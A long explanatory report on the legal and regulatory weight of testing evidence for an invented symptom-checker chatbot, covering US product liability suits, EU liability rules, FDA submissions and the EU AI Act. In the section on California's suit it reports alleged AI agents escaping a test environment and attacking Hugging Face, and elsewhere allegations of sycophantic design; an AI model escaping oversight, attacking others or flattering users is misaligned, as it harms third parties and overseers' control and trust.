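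The company may point to a line in its terms saying that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice, but a jury could easily find that inadequate for a product meant to tell people whether they need urgent care. OpenAI is disputing a duty to warn in a very different case, a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. The maker of a symptom chatbot would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a user having a heart attack.

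### Why compliance with regulations is usually not enough

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a jury can find a chatbot defective even if the company followed every regulation that applied to it, though the jury may take that compliance into account. Breaking a safety regulation, however, makes the product defective with respect to the risk that the regulation addresses. The usual reason for the difference is that regulations set a minimum, and the regulator may not have foreseen the problem or may have lacked some of the facts.

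Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. The plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate or the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. Federal law can also block state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most such claims over medical devices that have passed the US Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. A voluntary draft guide such as NIST's has no such effect, though either side's expert could cite it as evidence of good practice.

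### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

Plaintiffs are now applying these theories to chatbots. In Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy brought together twelve suits against OpenAI from four counties as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). A memorandum by plaintiffs' lawyers describes the first eight, all of which concern GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. Five concern deaths. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed and sold GPT-4o without "reasonable safety testing and guardrails" and that the model fostered psychological dependency. None of them pleads inadequate testing as a separate claim. The memorandum lists strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with unfair business practices and, in some cases, other claims such as wrongful death.

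National Law Review summarizes allegations that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design", its tendency to flatter and agree with users, would affect their mental health. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege in their complaint that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google product. They also allege that OpenAI tested the model on isolated prompts, although their son had talked with it for months. The invented company's one-message test conversations have the same weakness.

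OpenAI denies liability. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, it said that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In a public statement that August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A jury would probably take that statement as support for the complaint's criticism of testing with isolated prompts, although it doesn't show that longer tests would have prevented the death.

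OpenAI also calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review. The distinction matters because strict product liability applies to products. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, and it would become much more important whether OpenAI tested as a reasonable developer would have.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling so far on whether an AI chatbot app counts as a product. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app in a Florida federal court. In 2025 the judge let most claims proceed, treating the app as a product because the allegations focused on particular design features. The judge also wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. The parties announced a settlement in January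 2026, before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether the company had tested it adequately. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts.

The coordination order found that the cases were complex and shared enough questions to go before one judge, and it paused them until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The order didn't address whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective or whether OpenAI tested it enough, and no later ruling in the proceeding appears to have settled those questions. The claims about rushed testing remain allegations until the evidence comes out, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the first eight cases to need testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees and 15 experts.

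*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four new private suits in San Francisco in October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the proceeding. Two other suits in California state court resemble the invented heart-attack case. In one, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led to a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In the other, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The 520 conversations wouldn't cover the epilepsy case, because nobody in them asked how to stop taking a drug.

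### Missing product data in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* did reach a verdict, and it shows what can happen when a company can't or won't produce a record of what its product did. In 2019, a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, reached for a dropped phone in Key Largo, Florida. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025, a federal jury found that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. It assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's damages came to about $243 million, made up of a third of the $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

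For years Tesla said it didn't have the detailed data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered material from the car's computer showing that the car had sent a data file to Tesla within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla eventually found the file on its servers and said it had made an honest mistake. The data helped the plaintiffs reconstruct what Autopilot had detected before the impact. Without it, they would have had to rely much more on the account of a driver who had been looking for a phone. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely to blame, having overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

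Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. We can't tell from the verdict how much the missing data influenced the jury, so we can't say that the data decided the case. The plaintiffs also had evidence about how Tesla marketed Autopilot and which roads it let drivers use Autopilot on.

US courts can penalize a party that loses electronic evidence, but they reserve the strongest penalties for intentional loss. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve data and the data can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavorable only after finding that the party meant to keep it from its opponent. If the invented company had deleted its logs by accident, it could lose its best evidence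 without facing that presumption.

### California's suit over OpenAI's test conditions

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. Because these aren't product liability claims, the state doesn't have to prove that a product was defective or that a defect injured a particular customer. It seeks penalties and court orders rather than compensation for victims.

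In the ChatGPT cases the plaintiffs complain that OpenAI tested too little, whereas California alleges that its testing was dangerous. California's complaint says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and ran them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", from which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

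The California Attorney General also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI withheld records. The company allegedly responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, nobody outside the company, including the state, can tell whether the 80 cases were minor or serious, or how many tests they came from.

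According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer wasn't yet due in early December. No court has ruled on the allegations.

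Eight attorneys general from other states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. In such a suit, a company can be liable for what it says about a test. The invented company could truthfully advertise that its scorer found no dangerous advice in 520 conversations. But if it advertised the chatbot as "proven safe", a state could use the same test record to argue that the claim was misleading.

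### The EU's new product liability rules

Changes to European law on defective products will soon make testing records more important. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date a day earlier.

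A directive requires member states to change their own laws, also by December 9, and claimants sue under those laws. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so. Ten other states had published draft bills: Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden. Germany's cabinet had adopted its bill in December 2025, but the bill was still in parliament the following June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). A claimant would need to check whether the state has since changed its law, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. In a state that misses the deadline, a claimant would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they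 can.

Liability doesn't depend on fault, just as in US strict liability. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so OpenAI's service argument would probably fail in Europe. But the directive also says that information is not a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because it printed bad health advice, which was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. A chatbot company could argue that its advice is information too. That argument looks weak, because the claim would be about an AI system that produces bad advice, and the directive expressly covers AI systems. No court has decided the point under the new rules.

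Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and, for a product meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, and a chatbot that tells people when to seek urgent care has a similar purpose. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice would help the company even less than in the US.

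### Article 9: disclosure

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This is a bigger change in much of Europe than it would be in the US, where parties already have wide access to each other's documents. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an easily understandable form.

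According to the preamble, the evidence can include new documents the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A court could therefore order the invented company to produce a table of its 520 messages sorted by symptom. But Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it probably doesn't let a court order the company to send every message ten more times. The claimant would need another way to get those results, such as hiring an expert. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) points out that the directive doesn't define "evidence" or specify exactly what counts as failing to disclose it, which leaves those questions to national lawmakers and courts.

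### Article 10: presumptions of defect and causation

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage suffered, which could include duties under the EU AI Act;
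- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The presumption of defect for failing to disclose evidence doesn't depend on bad intent, at least in the text of the directive. A company in Tesla's position, which failed to find relevant data on its own servers, could face this presumption in Europe, whereas a US federal judge would first have to find that it meant to hide something.

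Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. According to the preamble, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and claimants needn't explain how an AI system works to show that they face these difficulties.

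The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. Jones Day says that some states, including Sweden, interpret them as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, and that makers of complex products will have to prove safety without the claimant first proving a defect. That goes further than the directive. Its preamble says that it aims to avoid reversing the burden, and a claimant in a complex case must still show that a defect is likely. The practical difference will depend on what national courts accept as "likely".

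### Article 11: undiscoverable defects and other defenses

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, either at the time of sale or while the product remained under its control. The preamble defines this as the most advanced knowledge accessible, not just what the company itself knew. A company that tested carefully by its own standards therefore can't use this defense if a better-informed tester could have found the defect.

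EU member states may limit this defense or leave it out. According to Jones Day, Finland's draft law omits it, while Sweden's and Germany's drafts keep it. As in the US, complying with the law is not a general defense. Under Article 11, compliance exempts a company only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect.

A company can normally also defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market, but not if the defect comes from software or updates under the company's control. If the invented company rewrote the system prompt a week after its test and made the chatbot more dangerous, it would still be liable for the result.

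### The heart-attack claim under the directive

Suppose Germany's new law is in force by 2027 and closely follows the directive. The company releases its chatbot there that year, and a user follows its advice to stay at home, as in the US case. The user's transcript of the conversation and medical records showing a heart attack that night would probably make the claim plausible enough for a court to order the company to disclose the example test record.

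The user would first argue that the advice was an obvious malfunction. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, where nobody disputes that something went wrong. But the company could produce a physician who thinks the advice was defensible given what the user had typed, and the court might then decide that the malfunction wasn't obvious. In that case, the user would rely on the rule for complex cases and offer the expert's 26 dangerous responses in 5,200 as evidence that a defect is likely. If the court accepts that, the company has to rebut the presumption.

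The 520 conversations help the company much less at that point, because the uncertainty in a clean result now counts against the company, as it would before a regulator. Even if the scoring was perfect, the record doesn't rule out a rate of nearly six dangerous answers per 1,000 urgent conversations. The company might do better to dispute causation, for instance with evidence that the damage to the user's heart occurred before the conversation began.

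The company would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because the user's expert found it by sending each of the company's own messages ten times.

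## What a medical device submission must show

A court considers the 520 conversations after an injury, but a medical device regulator can consider them before the company sells the chatbot. In the US, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

The company might not have to apply, because the FDA has long chosen not to enforce its device requirements against some low-risk health software, including programs that ask users about their symptoms and recommend a type of health care facility. But the company couldn't count on that policy, because a chatbot that answers in free text does more than a questionnaire, and wrong advice about chest pain isn't a low risk. The policy may also change, since FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a new draft of it among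 the device center's priorities. The rest of this section assumes that the company has to apply.

### Valid scientific evidence

A manufacturer may send the FDA any evidence it likes. Under section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), however, the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence" to decide whether a device is safe and effective. That can come from

- well-controlled investigations;
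- partially controlled studies;
- studies and objective trials without matched controls;
- well-documented case histories by qualified experts;
- reports of significant human experience with a device already on the market.

Qualified experts must also be able to conclude from the evidence, "fairly and responsibly", that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA doesn't count isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinions or reports with too little detail for scientific evaluation, which is the closest it comes to a rule of admissibility. It may still use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable, so it can count a single user's complaint against the chatbot but not a single user's praise in its favor.

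Under the rule, a well-controlled investigation needs a written plan with clear objectives, a suitable way of choosing subjects, steps to reduce bias and a comparison with a control. The device under test must be standardized, which for a chatbot would mean one fixed version with fixed settings.

The FDA considers a device safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed, and effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is for. So a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous advice could pass if it also sends many people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home. The company would need evidence of that benefit, which the example test record doesn't include.

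### 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval

How much the company has to prove depends on which of three routes it takes.

Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because the test is a comparison, the FDA asks for clinical data only when it needs them to judge whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

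A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate. The binding rules are in *De Novo Classification* (2021) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The manufacturer must show that its data are valid scientific evidence and that the device's probable benefit outweighs the probable harm. It must submit complete test reports, with protocols, and the results of every clinical investigation of the device. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, usually with "special controls" that later makers of the same type must also meet. The device can then serve as a predicate.

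Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer must show reasonable assurance that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and can't rely on resemblance to another product. Under *Riegel*, premarket approval blocks most state injury claims.

A company making a De Novo request must disclose unfavorable evidence, whereas a company in a lawsuit can leave the other side to find it. The eCFR rules require the requester to identify and analyze any other relevant data, from any source, that it knows or should know about, and to update a pending request with new safety findings. If an outside expert had already found 26 dangerous responses in 5,200 trials of the chatbot, the company would have to tell the FDA. The FDA can decline a request because of a material omission.

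### An AI submission in order

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, is the FDA's fullest account of what it wants from AI developers. The FDA put finishing it on the fiscal 2026 "B-list", its second tier of priorities. That fiscal year ended in September, and the FDA does not appear to have published a final version.

Even final guidance would be nonbinding, and "should" in these documents means the FDA recommends something but does not require it. A company can use another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations, but it then has to persuade the reviewers. *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes developers as "encouraged – and increasingly expected" to follow the draft's approach.

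A submission starts with the manufacturer's description of the intended use, which covers who will use the device, on which patients, in what setting and for what decision. The rest of the file depends on this description. For example, a tool that advises nurses on a telephone line needs different evidence from one that advises patients at home.

The FDA wants to know how the manufacturer kept the test data away from the people developing the model, because a model can do well on cases it has effectively seen before. In general, the test data should come from different clinical sites than the training data, and at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It is harder to show that test and training data are separate for a language model, since published case descriptions may be in its training data. If a manufacturer uses artificial data, it should explain how it generated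 them and why they are suitable.

The manufacturer then needs a reference standard, the best available determination of each patient's true condition. If clinicians provide it, the FDA asks for their number and qualifications, the instructions they followed, how much they disagreed and how they settled disagreements. The clinicians should make their determinations without knowing the device's output.

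Before the study begins, the manufacturer should write down what result would count as success, justify that threshold clinically and specify the analysis. Otherwise it could choose a threshold that the results already meet. It should also record which version of the software it tested and explain any differences from the version it will sell.

The draft sets no standard sample size. The manufacturer must justify its own, and the sample must be large enough to give the study a good chance of showing that a working device works. Reviewers usually expect a 95% two-sided confidence interval, a range of values for the true performance that are reasonably compatible with the data. The manufacturer compares one end of that range with the threshold it set in advance. The FDA generally does not accept comparing only the estimate with the threshold in the main analysis. Results from the same patient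 tend to be similar, so if some patients contribute several, the calculation must account for this or the interval will be too narrow.

Discarding cases can also make a device look better than it is. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app will probably appear more accurate, because some of the photographs it rejected were good pictures of difficult cases. The remedy is to report how many cases the software rejected and recalculate the results as if it had got all of them wrong.

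Good average performance can hide poor performance in one group, so the manufacturer should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease and clinical site. A subgroup needs enough patients to support a statistical conclusion only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

Human-factors testing examines how people use a device. Manufacturers must do it for devices where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. For example, a chatbot could correctly recommend urgent care in its fourth paragraph, but a frightened user might stop reading after the first.

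The last item is the labeling, which includes instructions and warnings. The law requires over-the-counter devices to have directions that let ordinary people use them safely. The FDA also recommends that the labeling state that the device uses AI, describe the test data and known limitations, and give performance figures with confidence intervals, all at a reading level that suits the users.

### IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI

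In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system the agency authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. The technology is now old, but its trial is a well-documented example of how a manufacturer can meet the requirements.

Staff at a primary care office take two photographs of each eye. The software then reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy, or that the images aren't good enough. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the manufacturer, IDx, tested the software at 10 primary care sites on diabetic patients with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training.

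For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes with a different camera. Three experienced readers at a specialist center graded the images by majority vote, without knowing IDx-DR's results. IDx paid for the trial but couldn't adjust the software during it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that an outside firm locked the system before the study and kept IDx away from the results until the data were final.

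The trial enrolled 900 patients, of whom 892 completed it. The reading center couldn't grade 40 of them and IDx-DR gave no usable result for another 33, leaving 819 for the analysis. The two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The table gives the results of the trial's planned statistical analysis, which differ slightly from the raw proportions from these counts.

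| | Value the trial had to rule out | Performance goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues say the system exceeded its goals. The whole confidence interval for specificity is above the goal, but for sensitivity only the estimate is above the 85% goal, because the interval extends down to 81.8%. The trial therefore showed that IDx-DR's sensitivity was above 75%, which was the formal test, but didn't rule out a sensitivity somewhat below 85%. Anyone who cites a "preset threshold" should specify which of the two numbers they mean.

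The investigators also ran a worst-case analysis that assumed IDx-DR had been wrong about every patient the reading center couldn't grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, still entirely above 75%.

A separate study checked whether the system gave consistent answers. Three operators using two cameras photographed 24 patients ten times each. Innolitics reports that, after five poor-quality image sets were excluded, the output was the same every time for 23 patients and differed once for the other.

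IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients with the disease. The FDA still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because the system could bring screening to people who weren't getting it. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found only 33% to 73% of cases. IDx-DR also flagged every trial patient with the more advanced grades of retinopathy. A company couldn't use the same 85% goal for a chatbot that handles heart attacks, because a missed case of early retinopathy can often be caught at the next screening, while somebody having a heart attack may not get another chance.

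An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in the trial to a more demanding reference standard, novice photographers and less selectively chosen patients. Later studies also found that accuracy depended on how researchers measured it. In a Dutch study cited in the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that sensitivity and specificity both fell when researchers counted patients whose eyes the system couldn't photograph or analyze.

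### The evidence behind other cleared devices

The special controls created for IDx-DR require clinical performance data, confidence intervals and human-factors testing from every later device of its type. They also forbid treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification. These rules are binding, whereas the 2025 draft only recommends similar measures for AI devices in general. Aeye Health, a competitor, took the easier 510(k) route in 2022 but still had to supply clinical data. Its device had a sensitivity of 93% (confidence interval 83% to 97%), according to Innolitics.

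Many AI devices reached the market with less public evidence. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford reviewed FDA summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which test a device on data already collected. The summaries for 59 devices gave no sample size, and the median for the others was 300. Only 17 summaries reported considering performance in demographic subgroups. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked at 521 authorizations and found no published clinical validation for 226, about 43%.

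Both reviews relied on public documents, and manufacturers give the FDA more than the agency publishes. The FDA may therefore have seen a sample size that a public summary omits. But because of such omissions, a court or a hospital can't learn much about a device's testing from its FDA clearance.

### What happens when the model changes

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2018, IDx filed a protocol specifying how much its software could change before a new submission was needed. Version 2.3 later went through its own 510(k), recorded in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

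For software that changes every few months, this is slow. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
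- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without seeking a new authorization for each one. The agency updated the guidance in August 2025. It covers all three routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

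With a plan, the manufacturer can skip the paperwork but still has to do the testing, because a small change to a language model can affect seemingly unrelated answers. If the manufacturer adds a line about chest pain to the system prompt, the chatbot might also become more or less cautious about headaches. The manufacturer would have to test every kind of advice it wants to claim is safe, not just the advice it meant to change.

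A good protocol would also set aside new messages for each update and choose the pass mark in advance. If staff send the same 520 messages to each update and adjust the prompt until none of the responses is dangerous, they have turned their test data into development data.

The hardest change to plan for is replacing the underlying model. Suppose the company rents its model from another developer, which retires that model after a year. The company can't describe the replacement's behavior in its plan, because the replacement may not exist when the company files it. An approved plan could more easily cover a new system prompt or retraining on more data of the same kind.

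### Generative devices and open-ended inputs

The FDA has twice asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI. The panel's advice doesn't bind the agency. The first meeting, in November 2024, covered generative devices in general. The panel discussed problems including false statements that sound plausible, and manufacturers who build on another company's model without knowing how that company trained it. A device that resembles an existing one might also raise new safety questions because it uses generative AI, and those questions would rule out a 510(k).

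At the November 2025 meeting, which was about mental health, the FDA asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with depression, and then variations such as selling it without a prescription. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but no generative device for mental health. The company with the symptom chatbot should check for newer authorizations before it files, because a cleared chatbot with the same intended use could be its predicate. Without a predicate, it would have to make a De Novo request or, if the FDA thought special controls couldn't manage the risk, seek premarket approval.

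Open-ended inputs make the evidence harder to collect whichever route applies. IDx-DR accepts four photographs from one model of camera, rejects poor-quality images and gives one of two answers about one disease, so a trial with a few hundred patients can cover much of the range of inputs it will receive. Users can type anything into the chatbot, including questions about a child, a pregnancy or a drug overdose, and each of these is a different medical task with its own correct answers.

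The company could make testing much easier by narrowing the product. It could limit the intended use to adults with chest pain, have the chatbot ask a fixed series of questions, and direct everybody else to a nurse. The product would be less useful to customers, and some of the problem would remain, since the FDA recommends testing how a device handles reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs. People will ask the chatbot about stomach problems, for example, and the company would have to show that the chatbot refers them elsewhere.

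### What the FDA would find missing

Under the eCFR rules, the FDA has 15 days to check whether a De Novo request is complete enough to review. The company's logs, version number, settings and system prompt would be useful, but the example test record lacks the test protocol, software hazard analysis and proposed labeling that a request also needs.

Suppose the company writes those documents and files again. In IDx-DR's terms, the chatbot's observed sensitivity is 100%, with a two-sided 95% interval that starts at 99.3%, if the trials are independent and the scoring is right. Its specificity is unknown because every message described urgent symptoms. The IDx trial included 621 patients without the disease, so the FDA could see how many people the system would refer unnecessarily. Weighing the chatbot's benefits against its risks requires a similar figure for unnecessary referrals.

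The company also has no proper reference standard. Its staff decided which symptoms were urgent, and the file doesn't show that any of them had medical training. The scoring model can't make up for this, because it checks only whether a response told the user to wait or manage the symptoms at home. It would have marked a refusal to discuss medical problems as not dangerous. A reviewer would want to know how many of the 520 responses were such refusals.

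It is also unclear from the file when the company chose its messages and its pass mark. Zero failures would meet almost any pass mark, but the file doesn't show why staff stopped at 520 messages, or whether they had tried the same messages on earlier versions and fixed the failures. If they had, the result partly measures how well they fixed the failures on those particular messages.

No real patient took part either, so the company can't report results by age or sex, or show that users understood the advice and acted on it. Nobody sent any message twice, so the company has nothing comparable to IDx's study of repeated photographs.

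The FDA would probably regard the 520 conversations as a preliminary laboratory test and ask for a clinical study. Patients at several emergency departments and ordinary clinics could describe their symptoms to the chatbot before seeing anybody, while staff made sure its advice didn't delay anyone's treatment. Physicians who hadn't seen that advice would then decide how urgently each patient had needed care. The company would do better to run this study before it files. IDx took about six months just to enroll its 900 patients, and the FDA treats a De Novo request as withdrawn if the applicant doesn't fully answer a request for more information within 180 days.

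## What conformity assessment under the EU AI Act asks of testing

To sell the chatbot in Europe, the company would go to a notified body, as makers of risky products usually do. The EU has no central agency that approves medical devices, and notified bodies are organizations that its member states have designated to check products against the law. The notified body's check is one form of conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. In the other form, the maker checks its own product.

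The EU AI Act uses both forms for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed those duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that the EU's older safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

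### Thresholds set before the test

The act's central rule on testing is *Article 9*, available in the European Commission's online edition of the amended law. A provider must identify the risks of its system, estimate them for both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. Testing must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the act's other requirements. The provider must test before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose.

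For the chatbot, the metric could be the share of urgent conversations that end in dangerous advice, and the threshold could be one in 200. The example test record has such a metric but no threshold, so the company would have to write one down before its next test, as it would for an FDA study.

The act doesn't specify how to compare a result with a threshold, and the choice of method can decide whether the 520 conversations are enough. If the company compares only the observed rate, zero failures is below a threshold of one in 200. If it has to rule out a rate of one in 200 with 95% confidence, the same result falls short, because the true rate could still be as high as one in 174. With a threshold of one in 100, the company would pass either way. The FDA's draft guidance settles this by calling for a confidence interval. Under the AI Act, the company could argue for the easier comparison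 until a standard or an assessor rules it out.

The company will find it harder to show that the chatbot performs "consistently", because staff sent each message only once. Article 9 also requires providers to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. Teenagers will ask a symptom chatbot for advice, but the file doesn't show whether any of the 520 messages was written as if by a teenager.

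### Declaring a level of accuracy

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The company would therefore have to publish a figure it could defend. A fair declaration would give the upper limit on the failure rate, describe the messages, and include the missing figure for unnecessary referrals.

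Under Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when people use the system. For example, someone describing symptoms to a chatbot might misspell one, contradict an earlier message or mention arm pain only at the end. The article also covers deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

Machine learning researchers usually measure robustness against a specified change in the inputs, such as a given number of typing errors, but the act doesn't specify one. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identified shortcomings in the act's robustness provisions and tried to connect their legal terms with the research. The act requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

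### Quality management and the technical file

The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for how the company works, so a good test result for one version of the chatbot isn't enough. The procedures must cover which tests to run before, during and after development and how often to run them, as well as data handling, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The company would need a rule for when to test again, for instance after every change to the system prompt. A small company can have simpler procedures as long as they don't lower the level of protection.

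The evidence itself goes into a technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must include

- the testing procedures and the main characteristics of the test data;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, with an explanation of why they are appropriate;
- the test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for, and its foreseeable unintended outcomes;
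- any pre-trained models from other companies, and how the provider used or modified them.

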